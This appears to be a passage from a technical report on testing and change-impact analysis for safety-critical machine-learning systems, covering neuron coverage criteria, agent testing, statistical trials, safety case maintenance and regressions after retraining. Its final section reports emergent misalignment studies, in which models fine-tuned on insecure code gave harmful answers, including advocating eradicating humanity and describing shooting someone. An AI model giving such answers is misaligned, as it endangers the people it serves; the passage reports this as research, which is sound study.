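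The missing link in the simplified brake map has the same cause. If nobody wrote a requirement that the camera's images keep resembling the training data, or code to check that they do, the tests could run every line of the camera and runtime software without revealing the omission.

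## Experiments on coverage criteria for neural networks

Ordinary code coverage is of little use for a neural network, because a single image can run nearly all the code. Pei, Cao and colleagues found in *DeepXplore* (2017) that in most of the systems they tested, one random input ran 100% of the code but activated fewer than 10% of the neurons. Researchers therefore tried measuring activity inside the network instead of counting lines of code.

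### Neuron coverage

A neuron is one small step in the network's calculation. It multiplies each of its inputs by a weight and adds up the results. In many networks, it then passes on the total if that is positive, and otherwise passes on zero. Pei and colleagues defined neuron coverage as the share of neurons that at least one test activates:

coverage = |{*n* in *N* : out(*n*, *x*) > *t* for at least one *x* in *T*}| / |*N*|

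Here *N* is the set of all neurons, *T* is the set of test inputs, out(*n*, *x*) is the output of neuron *n* for input *x*, and *t* is a threshold that the tester chooses. If a picture of a red car activates five of a network's eight neurons, the coverage is 62.5%.

Neuron coverage is based on the idea that neurons respond to features of the input, so an inactive neuron may represent something the network has learned but the tests have not used. Pei and colleagues imagine a network that tells faces from cars, with one neuron for noses and another for the colour red. The network might mistake a clown with a red nose for a car, and random tests are unlikely to include a red nose. Neuron coverage would not expose that omission either, because a picture of an ordinary face and a picture of a red car would together activate both neurons.

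Pei and colleagues built DeepXplore, a tool that compares several networks trained for the same task. It alters an image step by step until one network disagrees with the others, and it also tries to activate neurons that no earlier test has activated. It found thousands of errors in 15 networks. One driving network correctly steered left on the original image but steered right, into a guardrail, when the tool darkened the image slightly. The camera update in the simplified brake example could cause a similar error.

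These results don't show how much neuron coverage contributed, because the tool also searched directly for disagreements between networks. Pei and colleagues point out that high coverage alone may not expose many errors. Comparing networks can also miss errors they share. If all of them were trained on images in which every pedestrian casts a shadow, they might all miss a pedestrian without one, and the tool would report no disagreement.

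Altering an image to activate a particular neuron is also much like choosing test inputs by reading the code, which aviation guidance tells developers not to do.

The coverage figure also depends heavily on the threshold, which no safety requirement specifies. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) measured coverage for unaltered images on eight networks, with outputs scaled from 0 to 1. Average coverage was 86% at a threshold of 0, 23% at 0.2, 5% at 0.5 and 1% at 0.75.

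Later criteria measure each neuron's output in more detail. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) defines several. One splits the range of outputs a neuron produced on the training data into sections and counts how many the tests reach. Another counts neurons whose output goes outside that range. If a camera update pushed more neurons' outputs outside their training ranges, the second count would rise, even though the network was now working with images unlike its training data.

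### Criteria modelled on MC/DC

Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, adapted the idea behind MC/DC, that tests should show each condition affecting a decision on its own. They treat a neuron as a decision and the neurons in the previous layer as its conditions. Their main criterion, sign-sign coverage, requires two inputs between which one condition neuron and the decision neuron each switch on or off, while no other neuron in the condition neuron's layer switches. Three further criteria replace one or both switches with a change in value whose minimum size the tester chooses. Sun and colleagues used factors of two and five, and describe these choices as experimental.

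Sign-sign coverage is weaker evidence of an independent effect than MC/DC. In one of Sun and colleagues' worked examples, three neurons feed a fourth, whose total is 2 × (first) − 7 × (second) + (third):

| | First neuron | Second neuron | Third neuron | Total for the fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Input 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | −14 |

Their definition counts a total of exactly zero as "on", so the second neuron, whose total was zero for input 1, doesn't switch. Only the first neuron in the previous layer does. The fourth neuron also switches, so the pair of inputs covers the link between the first neuron and the fourth. But switching off the first neuron would only have reduced the fourth neuron's total from 0.8 to zero, which still counts as "on". The fall to −14 came from the second neuron, which is allowed to change in value as long as it doesn't switch. A condition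 in ordinary code can't change without switching, because it is either true or false.

Sun and colleagues tried the criteria on ten small networks that recognise handwritten digits. Their tests covered between 87% and 100% of the neuron pairs, depending on the network and criterion. Between 2% and 21% of the test pairs revealed an adversarial example, an input altered enough to change the network's answer but so slightly that a person would hardly notice. They looked for the smallest change to the image that would satisfy each criterion, so they were likely to find adversarial examples whether or not the criteria were useful.

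The number of pairs grows quickly; two layers of 1,000 neurons have a million pairs between them. In an example run in *Tutorials on Testing Neural Networks* (2021), sign-sign coverage had reached only 0.003% by the tenth step, or four of 116,000 pairs. A relaxed version, in which several condition neurons may switch at once, reached 0.45% by its second step, but it no longer demonstrates the independence that the criterion was meant to show.

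### Whether coverage rises with the number of faults found

*An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) gives structural criteria a better chance than others of entering certification, because they resemble established measures for ordinary software. This argument rests on familiarity. Several studies have tested whether the criteria also help to find faults.

Li, Ma and colleagues (2019) argued in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* that the search for adversarial examples had probably found the errors that earlier researchers credited to coverage. These examples occur throughout the finely divided space that the criteria define, while natural images are very sparse in it. According to *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?* (2022), Li and colleagues also found no correlation between a test set's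 coverage and the number of natural images in it that the network got wrong. They described their work as preliminary.

Harel-Canada and colleagues ran a much larger experiment, with eight networks that read digits, classify small photographs or steer a car. They repeatedly took 100 images and altered them with two standard methods for creating adversarial examples. They added a term to these methods that rewards activating more neurons, and varied its weight. This produced 2,095 test sets with more than 200,000 images in total.

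They then measured the correlation between neuron coverage and the share of attacks that succeeded. Only 2 of 64 comparisons showed a strong positive correlation (0.7 or more), and 33 showed a negative one. Images also tended to be less realistic when coverage was higher. Of 64 correlations between coverage and realism, 44 were negative and only one was strongly positive.

On average, 65% of attacks succeeded without the extra term and 35% at its highest weight. Some of this drop is unsurprising, since a method that pursues two goals will often do worse at the first. The experiment is therefore good evidence against raising neuron coverage for its own sake, but weaker evidence about whether coverage could help a team choose between two sets of ordinary road images.

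*Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) compared the coverage of 200 test sets without trying to increase it. Each set had 1,000 images, and the share of adversarial examples varied between sets. The correlation between that share and sign-sign coverage was −0.54, so sets with more adversarial examples tended to have lower coverage. The experiment was small, with one network and one type of attack, but the study reached a similar conclusion for five other structural criteria.

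Most of this research counts wrong answers, but one fault can cause many wrong answers. If a detector misses people in dark clothing in 50 images, the team may have only one problem to fix. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) therefore groups wrong answers that seem to share a cause and counts each group as one fault.

A further limitation is that researchers have hardly tested the criteria on anything except adversarial examples, as Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) point out in *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”*. Developers also make mistakes in training code and choose poor settings, and networks get ordinary images wrong. Kim and colleagues recommend testing the criteria on real faults or, until there is a good collection of those, on networks with deliberately inserted mistakes.

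They also examined Neural Coverage, a prominent criterion from 2023 that measures how much neurons' outputs vary, both individually and together. They found that adding tests can lower the score. For example, if two tests produce outputs of +10 and −10 in one neuron, the variance is 100. Adding two tests with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers the variance to 62.5.

Neural Coverage ignores any test that lowers the score, so the result depends on the order of the tests. When Kim and colleagues shuffled the same images, the score varied by up to 10.4%. The score also has no maximum, so a team can't use it to decide when to stop testing.

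### Language models and agents

Work from 2025 and 2026 has not resolved the doubts about neuron coverage. A 2025 survey, *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, still lists the relationship between structural coverage and the goals of testing as an open challenge. In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) tested seven coverage criteria on five language models. Inputs that caused errors raised coverage by only 0.32% more than inputs with random noise did. This suggests that coverage rises mainly when inputs are unfamiliar, whether or not the model gets them wrong.

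The criteria did better as measures of variety. Coverage was a good measure of the variety of inputs in 26 of 33 configurations, and of the variety of categories in 30, so a team could use it to notice repetitive tests. But when Ren and colleagues used coverage to guide the creation of new tests, the number of adversarial examples rose by less than 5%.

They studied types of model including BERT and GPT-2, which are far smaller than current frontier models. *RACC* (2026) describes the older criteria as impractical for large language models because they require too much computation, and proposes measuring coverage in a model's internal representations instead of neuron by neuron.

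Agents are a different case because much of an agent is ordinary code. An agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as a web browser, and code called a harness connects the model to its tools. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (2026) examined decisions in harness code that depend on the model's output. Of 165 decisions about handling tool actions, existing tests covered every outcome for 63, only some outcomes for 38, and none for 64. They fully covered only half of the 30 policy guards. Each group was the best covered in its category.

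Coverage has its usual meaning here. If no test has triggered a guard that blocks a forbidden action, an engineer can find out which requirement the guard serves and write a test from it.

The behaviour of the whole agent is harder to measure. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) finds no widely accepted standard for deciding when a team has tested an agent enough, so each project relies on its own judgement. Researchers have proposed several things to count:

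- *AgentAssay* (2026) defines five measures, of which the simplest is the share of available tools that the agent used during testing. If it used 3 of 10, coverage is 30%. A tool that the agent called once with a trivial input counts as much as one it used in many different ways.
- *Skill Coverage* (2026) counts the written constraints in an agent's instructions that came into play during a test, whether or not the agent obeyed them. A language model labels the records, after the researchers have compared its labels with people's.
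- Tambon and Chenouard (2026), in *Prompt Coverage Adequacy*, deal with code that a language model has written. They estimate how well the tests cover the requirements in the prompt. When they used this measure to guide the creation of tests, it uncovered over 30% more faults than code coverage did.

These measures have an advantage over neuron coverage, because people can say what an unused tool or untested constraint is for. Like requirements coverage, though, they leave out anything nobody wrote down.

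### Covering the operating domain and the data

A team can also measure coverage from outside the network by counting the conditions under which it has tested the system. Under EASA's guidance, the tests should cover every pair of conditions, which comes to 1,125 pairs in the earlier example of ten conditions with five ranges each. Each test covers 45 pairs, so a few dozen well-chosen tests could cover them all. But one successful test on a wet road in low sun is little evidence that the next will succeed, so the team also needs enough tests of each combination.

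The overall percentage can hide the most important gap. Suppose the braking team has covered all the pairs and then adds the camera software's release as an eleventh condition. All its tests used release 1. Release 2 then adds 50 untested pairs, one for each range of the other ten conditions. Coverage falls only to 96%, although the team has never tested the software now in the car. The list of missing pairs shows this gap, but only if somebody included the camera software as a condition.

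Teams can also compare two sets of data directly, as *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) does. For the brake, a useful figure would be:

share missing = combinations found in use but not in the training data / combinations found in use

If the new camera's images contained 400 combinations of brightness, distance and clothing, and 60 never occurred in the training images, the share would be 15%. The 2022 paper presents its results as a rebuttal of Li and colleagues. But Li and colleagues criticized coverage measured inside the network, so both could be right.

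Some combinations matter more than others, and a network may handle a new one well. A missing combination is therefore a reason to collect data or run more tests, but it doesn't prove there is a fault. It is still easier to act on than an inactive neuron, because the team knows which images to look for.

In one method, a second network compresses each input into a few features and the tester counts combinations of them, so nobody has to choose the conditions by hand. Kim and colleagues report that this measure correlates strongly with fault detection. But the features may not correspond to anything a person would name, so a missing combination can be hard to turn into a requirement.

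EASA (2024) published the results of a two-year research project on ways to meet its learning assurance objectives. The three main topics were the representativeness of data, guarantees that performance carries over to new data, and the robustness of models and training algorithms.

### What failure-free trials can support

Statistical testing needs no information about the inside of the network. The calculation resembles the one for service history, with trials in place of hours. Suppose a system has a probability *p* of failing in each trial, and the trials are independent. The probability of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the 95% upper bound on *p*, set this probability to 5%:

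(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* · ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost equal to −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

A team that runs 3,000 trials without a failure can claim, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is at most about 0.1%. If the true rate were higher, fewer than one in 20 such test campaigns would finish without a failure. One failure raises the bound to about 0.16%, and the team would then need about 4,740 trials in total, with no second failure, to support the original claim.

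Above all, the trials must resemble actual use. Pai says a key requirement in defining the operating domain is a careful description of how often different inputs occur. Suppose the brake fails for 1% of pedestrians in the shade and never in the sun. If only 5% of the test pedestrians are in the shade, the failure rate in testing is 0.05%, and the team has a 22% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. If half the pedestrians on real roads are in the shade, the brake will fail for 0.5% of all pedestrians, five times the rate the team claimed. More trials with the same mix would not correct this.

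The trials must also be independent, and images of the same pedestrian are not. If 3,000 images show only 250 pedestrians, the bound could be as weak as 1.2%.

The system must also stay the same, or the results will be out of date. If a team retrains after each failure and every version still fails 0.1% of the time, there is about a 40% chance that one of the first ten versions will pass 3,000 fresh trials by luck.

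Finally, the bound holds only if somebody notices every failure. It also doesn't apply to an attacker, who would choose the inputs most likely to cause a failure.

As with service history, the method is impractical when failures must be very rare.

### Criteria for code and for networks compared

| Criterion | What the team counts | What a shortfall means | Can it point to a missing requirement? | What to do |
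|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements coverage | Written requirements that have a test | Nobody has tested a requirement | No, it includes only written requirements | Write the test |
| Statement and decision coverage | Statements run and outcomes produced | The tests missed some code | Yes, if no requirement explains the code | Find out whether a test or requirement is missing, or the code is dead or deactivated |
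| MC/DC for code | Conditions that change a decision on their own | No test demonstrates a condition's effect | Yes, if no requirement explains the condition | Return to the requirement, then add a test or correct the code |
| Coverage of an agent's harness | Outcomes of decisions that depend on the model's output | Nobody has tested how the code handles some outputs | Yes, as for other code | Write a test from the requirement, or write the missing requirement first |
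| Tool and constraint coverage for agents | Tools used and written constraints that came into play | Nobody has tested part of what the agent can do or must obey | Sometimes, if a tool has no stated purpose | Add a test or remove the tool |
| Neuron coverage | Neurons active above a threshold | The tests may be repetitive | No, individual neurons have no requirements | Check the variety of the tests, but don't treat the figure as a target |
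| MC/DC-like criteria for networks | Pairs of neurons that change together in a set way | Often only that there are too many pairs to cover | No | No clear action follows |
| Operating-domain coverage | Combinations of conditions in the tests | Nobody has tested the system in some of its stated conditions | Sometimes, if nobody has specified what the system should do there | Add tests or narrow the operating domain |
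| Dataset coverage | Combinations found in use that also occur in the training data | The network meets conditions it did not train on | Yes, if the data requirements leave out a condition | Collect data, test and possibly retrain, or restrict use |
| Failure-free trials | Independent, realistic trials without a failure | There is too little evidence for the claimed failure rate | No, though investigating a failure may reveal one | Run more trials or claim a higher failure rate |

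## Impact analysis with an incomplete map: methods, surveys and field trials

When somebody changes a system, engineers use impact analysis to decide which test results and coverage figures they can still rely on.

The basic procedure needs only a map of recorded dependencies. An engineer marks the changed item, follows every arrow leading from it, marks the items at the other end, and repeats this from each new item until there is nothing new to mark. The change might affect any of the marked items, so the engineer examines each one to decide whether it does and what to redo.

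### A change to the brake's camera software

Suppose the supplier of the emergency brake's camera releases an update that compresses images more heavily. The images are still 752 by 480 pixels but lose fine detail. In the simplified brake map, arrows lead from the camera software to the runtime software, then to the test report, and then to the top claim that the car brakes correctly.

The engineer marks all three items for examination, including the test report, and then asks why the camera software matters to the runtime software. The runtime software must be able to read the images, and it still can, so the engineer notes that the update doesn't affect the runtime software. That was the only recorded reason to doubt the test report, so the report stays in force.

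An arrow from the camera software to the training data would have prompted the engineer to ask whether the training images still look like the camera's. The network learned to recognise distant pedestrians from sharper images than the camera now produces, so it may miss more of these pedestrians than its requirements allow.

Even if the team repeats its tests, it may miss the problem because of the missing link. Running its stored test images through the same weights will give the same results as before, because neither has changed. The team needs test images with the new compression, and it will know this only if it has recognised the dependency.

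### Carrying a change through a safety case

*A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*, by Kelly and McDermid, describes a method for following a change through a safety argument. The method uses a diagram of the argument in Goal Structuring Notation, in which smaller claims support larger ones and evidence supports the smallest. The diagram also shows context, such as assumptions and operating limits, beside the claims that rely on it.

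Their method has a damage phase and a recovery phase. In the damage phase, the engineer identifies which item in the diagram the change calls into question and spreads the doubt by fixed rules:

- Doubt about a claim or a piece of evidence spreads to its links with the claims above it, the items below it and its context.
- Doubt about an item of context spreads to every claim that refers to it and to everything beneath those claims.

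The rules are deliberately pessimistic, and the engineer decides which of the marked items the change really affects. Kelly and McDermid recommend writing down the reason for each "no impact" decision. In the brake example, the engineer would write that the size and format of the images are unchanged. A reviewer who knows about neural networks might notice that this reason isn't enough.

For example, a nuclear reactor's trip system has to respond within five seconds. Two pieces of evidence support the claim that it does. An analysis of the code gave a worst-case time of 2.7 seconds, and the slowest response in tests was 2.4 seconds. Somebody later discovers a flaw in the analysis tool, which casts doubt on the 2.7-second figure and may cast doubt on the five-second claim. The test result still supports the claim by a wide margin.

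In the recovery phase, the engineer could accept the weaker argument, postpone the repair or repeat the analysis with a corrected tool. Kelly and McDermid think repeating the analysis is probably best. If the new figure were 2.9 seconds, the engineer would restate the lower claim, but the five-second claim would still hold. A repair can also damage another part of the argument, so the engineer has to check its effects in the same way.

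The trip system's argument withstands the flaw because it has a safety margin and two different kinds of evidence. The brake's argument is more fragile because its test images and simulated drives come from the same simulator, so a change to the real camera could undermine both.

Kelly and McDermid acknowledge that their diagrams record only some of the dependencies. For example, changing an analysis of how components fail can invalidate a later calculation of the system's failure rate, but the diagram may have no line between the two. The link between the camera software and the training data could be missing in the same way. A team could cover it by stating, beside the detector's claims, the assumption that the training images match the camera's. The update would then cast doubt on every claim that relies on the assumption, but this works only if someone thinks of the assumption beforehand.

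Some changes don't come with a change request. Kelly and McDermid give the example of a warning buzzer in British trains. The safety argument assumes that drivers respond to the buzzer, but if it sounds too often, they may learn to cancel it automatically. The assumption is then false, although nobody has changed the train. Jaradat and Graydon (2014), in *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change*, similarly warn that changes in a system's operation or environment can invalidate evidence, and that the effect might not be obvious.

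### How small gaps add up

The complete path from the camera update through the training data to the top claim has four links:

camera software → training data → weights → test report → top claim

If the team had recorded each link with a probability of 95%, independently of the others, the probability of a complete path would be:

0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81

If a team has a 95% chance of recording each link, independently of the others, almost one in five four-link paths would have a gap. For a ten-link path, the probability of a complete record falls to 60%. To have a 95% chance of recording every link in a four-link path, the team would need to record each one with a probability of almost 99%.

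The camera software also leads to the test report through the runtime software, and this second path raises the chance of tracing the update to the top claim to 94%. But the two paths give the engineer different reasons to doubt the report. In the compression example, the path through the runtime software was complete, and the engineer still kept the report.

Gaps are often not independent, because a team that skips one link may skip others for the same reason. This makes little difference to a single path as long as each link actually has a 95% chance of being recorded. The path then has a 95% chance of being complete if the gaps always occur together, and an 80% chance if they never do.

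A bigger problem is that 95% may be an average for the whole project. Rempel's audits found projects that had left out entire types of link. A project with 1,000 links that leaves out only the 50 between suppliers' software and training data has recorded 95% of its links, but it cannot trace any camera update to the training data. An auditor therefore needs a separate figure for each type of link.

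### Needless tests and stale evidence

Impact analysis can mark an item that a change doesn't affect, so the team wastes time and money on tests. It can also miss an affected item, which leaves a safety claim based on stale evidence. The team usually learns that tests were unnecessary when the results don't change, but it may not discover stale evidence until something goes wrong.

This difference justifies considerable caution. Suppose new tests of the detector would cost £20,000, and relying on an invalid report would cost an average of £10 million in recalls and injuries. Testing would then be cheaper if the chance that the update had invalidated the report was above 0.2%.

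However, too many false alarms are also a risk, because engineers who have dismissed 50 harmless warnings may dismiss the next one without much thought, as the train drivers did with their buzzer.

In *Safety Case Maintenance*, Cârlan, Gallina and Soima reviewed 26 approaches to keeping safety cases up to date, published between 2000 and 2020. By their assessment, 17 could flag parts of a safety case that a change had not affected. Only eight automatically traced effects beyond the items the change directly affected, and only two estimated the size of the effect. The review judged accuracy by the absence of false alarms, so it gives little indication of how often these approaches miss effects.

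Three of the approaches regenerate the affected part of the safety case from models of the system instead of following links. This keeps the safety case consistent with the models, but any dependency missing from the models will also be missing from the new safety case.

### What the rules require after a change

IEC 61508 and ISO 26262, the standards for industrial systems and cars, require impact analysis, according to *Model-Driven Discipline for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026). Cârlan and colleagues explain that under ISO 26262 the developer first analyses the impact of a change and then updates the safety case. UL 4600, a standard for self-driving vehicles, has the same two stages and also applies them to changes in the intended operating environment. None of the standards gives concrete techniques for doing this.

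Aviation's DO-178C likewise leaves much to the developer's judgement, as its rules on moving existing software to a new processor show.

Aviation has more specific rules for the tools that developers use to write and check aircraft software. These are in a companion document, DO-330. A tool that has been through its approval process, called qualification, can be reused in later projects under certain conditions. Zietsman, drawing on work by Pothon and colleagues, describes three cases:

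| What has changed | What the applicant has to do |
|---|---|
| Nothing: the tool's version, qualification level, records, requirements and environment are all the same | Nothing further; the earlier qualification still holds |
| Only the environment in which the tool operates | Show that the new environment is equivalent and that the tool's requirements still apply, or qualify the tool again |
| The tool itself | Qualify the tool again, using an impact analysis to decide which parts of the earlier qualification remain valid |

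After a change, the earlier approval lapses unless the applicant can show that it still holds. A change of any size requires new work if it affects what the tool's output can be used to prove. Otherwise, even a large change may not require any.

A rule similar to DO-330's would help with the brake, although DO-330 itself doesn't apply to a pedestrian detector. The camera update changes the environment of the weights but not the weights themselves. The team would have to show that the new images are equivalent to the old ones before relying on the test report, even if nobody had drawn an arrow from the camera software to the training data.

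The drawback is the extra work after harmless updates. Somebody also has to recognise that the camera software is part of the detector's environment, but that is easier than predicting every way a new release could affect the detector.

### How engineers do it in practice

*Practitioners' Perspectives on Change Impact Analysis for Safety-Critical Software* (2016) describes the process at a company whose industrial control system dates back to the 1980s. Every change to a formal document or piece of code needs an issue report, and engineers attach a completed impact analysis form to it. On the form they state, among other things, whether the problem is critical to safety, how the change affects the system's general functions and which library items it affects. The forms later become an important part of the safety case. Engineers spend an average of 50 to 100 hours a year on this work.

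In *An Industrial Survey of Safety Evidence Change Impact Analysis Practice* (2016), de la Vara, Borg and colleagues surveyed people who provide, check or request safety evidence. Between November 2013 and January 2014, they collected 97 valid responses from 28 countries. The respondents worked in 16 industries, most often aerospace, and had used 47 safety standards between them.

The survey asked how much software support respondents had when a particular kind of item changed. "Fully manual" covered work such as reading documents and asking colleagues. The last column combines tools that suggest possible effects with the few that determine them automatically. The remaining respondents had only limited help, such as a search function.

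| Changed item | Fully manual | Tool suggests or determines the impact |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | 32% | 52% |
| Traceability records | 25% | 48% |
| Requirements | 40% | 26% |
| Safety case | 56% | 16% |
| Assumptions and operating conditions | 68% | 11% |

Engineers thus had the least help with assumptions and operating conditions, such as the assumption that a camera's images resemble the training data. Respondents named 98 tools, but the commonly used ones included general programs such as Excel and Word.

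Half of the 90 people who answered the questions about problems said their tools were inadequate in most or all of their projects, and 47% regularly had difficulty estimating how much work a change would take. In most or all of their projects, 37% found it hard to know the consequences of a change because traceability was insufficient. Only five people had never had this problem. Only 16% regularly had links that were too detailed.

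One respondent complained of unexplained trace links, which make it hard to tell whether a change undermines the evidence. The engineer in the compression example had a related problem, because an arrow from the camera software to the runtime software doesn't show which properties of the images matter.

More experienced respondents reported the problems only slightly less often, which suggests that they come more from the records and the work itself than from a lack of practice.

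The survey also raised doubts about whether companies keep their safety cases up to date. About 29% of respondents said that changes elsewhere had affected safety cases in few or none of their projects. This is surprising because a safety case refers to many other documents. De la Vara and colleagues suspect that some companies neglect the updates, but they also suggest more innocent explanations, such as teams making most of their changes before the safety case refers to the documents.

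The survey's respondents came mainly through LinkedIn groups, mailing lists and personal contacts, so the sample may not represent the industry. The answers are also more than a decade old, but a review by Cârlan and colleagues of research up to 2020 still found that safety engineers in industry updated safety cases by hand.

### Suggestions from past changes

A company that has analysed thousands of changes has a record of what those changes affected. In *Supporting Change Impact Analysis Using a Recommendation System*, Borg, Wnuk and colleagues (2016) built ImpRec, a tool that uses such a record at a process automation company. For each new issue report, ImpRec searches for similar text and past links, then lists items that the change might affect. It concentrates on non-code items, for which engineers have fewer tools.

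The team tested ImpRec by simulating the arrival of 12 years of the company's issue reports. The first ten suggestions contained about 40% of the items that the changes had affected, so an engineer would have to find the rest some other way. The tool can remind an engineer of affected items, but an item's absence from the list is poor evidence that the change doesn't affect it.

Borg and colleagues also gave ImpRec to two development teams on different continents. The developers said in interviews that it was useful, and records of their activity suggested that it could support the work. In a talk that Cleland-Huang and colleagues summarise, Borg named two open problems: how to retrain the tool once people are using it, and how to adapt a safety-critical process to a new tool.

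ImpRec also has no past link to learn from if engineers overlooked a dependency in every earlier analysis. The simulation wouldn't count the omission as an error, because it compared ImpRec's suggestions with the company's own history.

### Trials with language models

Language models can use general knowledge as well as a project's records. *LLM-Driven Cost-Effective Requirements Change Impact Analysis* (Etezadi, Abualhaija and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a satellite system whose customer wants to replace an older network management protocol. One requirement is affected because it concerns network management, though it doesn't mention the protocol. A second requirement mentions the protocol but isn't affected, because it is about working with other systems. A search for the protocol's name would miss the first requirement and wrongly flag the second.

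The tool ProReFiCIA gives a model the change request and the full list of requirements. It then asks the model to recheck the requirements it didn't select, because models can overlook items in a long list. On an industrial data set that the researchers had not used to develop the tool, it found 85.7% of the affected requirements, and an engineer had to review only 3.0% of all the requirements. When the tool also retrieved background information about the system, it found 95.8%, and the share to review rose to 3.4%.

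Some of the same researchers worked with General Motors on a newer tool. *DRILS* (Etezadi, Darif and colleagues, 2026) tested it on three sets of 31 to 67 requirements for driver-assistance and other car systems. Two language models each propose a list of affected requirements with reasons, and a third chooses the final list. On average, the tool found 87.1% of the affected requirements, and 76.3% of its selections were correct. On the same data, only 41% of ProReFiCIA's selections were correct, so results from one project may not carry over to another.

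The models also received a graph of known dependencies between the requirements. The F1 score, which combines completeness and correctness, was 81% with the graph and 77% without it. The recorded links were useful, although the models found much of the impact from the text alone.

Together, the first two models found 91.0% of the affected requirements, but only about a fifth of their suggestions were correct. The third model filtered out most of the false alarms but also some correct suggestions, which lowered the share found to 87.1%. For the largest set, an engineer would have to review about 12 requirements per change without the filter and three or four with it. Where a missed requirement could contribute to an accident, the longer list may be worth the extra review time.

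Even in the better of these results, 87.1%, the tool misses about one affected requirement in eight. People compiled the lists of correct answers, so an effect that none of them recognised would not count as a miss.

Neither trial tested whether a model can trace a change to training data, weights or test reports. A language model might well flag that heavier compression could make a pedestrian detector less reliable, even though the camera's release notes and the data specification share few words. The brake team could then add the missing dependency to the map and test the detector on compressed images. Even if the model flagged nothing, the team would still have to show that the old test report applied to the new camera software.

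## Experiments on retraining and fine-tuning

Impact analysis saves work only if a change leaves some parts of the system unaffected. Trace links can't show which behaviours of a retrained network have stayed the same, so researchers have compared models before and after a change.

### "Changing Anything Changes Everything"

In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google argued that the inputs to a machine learning model are never really independent. If one input changes, the weights on all the others may change too. They called this principle "Changing Anything Changes Everything" and extended it to training settings, data selection and almost any other adjustment.

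Suppose a model estimates distance from two equally noisy sensors, so training gives each a weight of 50%. The first sensor then deteriorates until the variance of its errors is four times as large. The best weights are inversely proportional to the variance, so retraining changes them to 20% and 80%. The same error in the second sensor now shifts the estimate 1.6 times as much as before, even though that sensor hasn't changed.

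Even correcting an input can do harm, as in the earlier example of a camera update that brightens dark areas of the picture. Sculley and colleagues suggest keeping a frozen version of such an input until someone has checked the new one.

They also considered splitting the work among separate models, but combining the outputs can create new dependencies. Suppose three detectors decide by majority vote whether there is a pedestrian, and each misses a different 10 people out of 100. At least two detectors see each person, so the vote misses nobody. An engineer then improves the first detector so that it misses only five people, but the second detector already misses the same five. The vote now misses five people, although one detector has improved and the others haven't changed.

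Sculley and colleagues based the principle on engineering experience. The principle is that effects may spread, but it includes no estimate of how often they do or how large they are.

### Updates that break correct answers

Researchers began by counting the cases that an old model got right and its replacement gets wrong, known as negative flips. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defines the negative flip rate as:

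negative flip rate = cases the old model got right and the new one gets wrong / all cases

Overall accuracy only loosely constrains this rate. If an update raises a detector's accuracy on 10,000 images from 90% to 92%, the number of negative flips could be anywhere from zero to 800. At the upper end, the new detector corrects all 1,000 of the old mistakes and makes 800 new ones. Any of these new mistakes could surprise a driver who has learned where the old version works well.

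*Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021) found negative flips throughout its tests of language classifiers, even after the slightest changes to training. A team therefore can't assume that a small change to training will have a small effect on individual answers.

Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, tried to predict which questions a model would stop answering correctly after an update. In one of their examples, Qwen2.5 correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, but its successor, Qwen3, chose the howler monkey. Sheng and Lu tested signals such as the new model's confidence and the difference between the two models' predictions. No signal was best for every update. Confidence worked best for multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics, while comparing the models' predictions more often helped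 with harder mathematics and code.

These signals also require running the new model, so a team can't use them before retraining to predict which answers will break. They are mainly useful for limiting the damage afterward. Sheng and Lu showed that a system could send risky questions back to the old model, although they describe this as a proof of concept. They studied open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and for one coding test they had only 10 to 17 negative flips per update.

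### Narrow training with broad effects

Negative flips concern the task a model was trained to do. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that training on one task can also change a model's behaviour on unrelated ones. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples in which an assistant writes code with security flaws. The resulting model wrote insecure code and also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, including answers that advocated eradicating humanity. They called this effect emergent misalignment.

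*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect did not appear in the controls, where Betley and colleagues trained on secure code or on insecure code presented as educational. The rate of misaligned answers depended heavily on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) notes that the rate was 20% on eight questions Betley's team selected after seeing interesting answers, and 6% on 48 questions the team had registered in advance.

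Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and 12 open models. They trained one copy of each open model on secure code and another on insecure code, then asked both to complete 240 neutral sentences. One began, "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". The copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote about ending the friendship, while the copy trained on insecure code wrote about threatening the person with a gun and shooting them.

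They confirmed the effect in GPT-4o, but only two of the 12 open models showed it in both training runs, which used different random seeds. Three others showed it in only one run. A team that tested the first run of Llama-3.1-70B would have found no significant effect, while the second run, with the same data and settings, produced a clear one. A team therefore can't assume that test results for one set of weights hold for another set trained the same way.

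Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, measured which behaviours change. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 narrow data sets, giving 104 combinations, and tested eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy, with 3,202 test items. They left out items from the same field as the training data. They scored each change as a share of the room for things to get worse:

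shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

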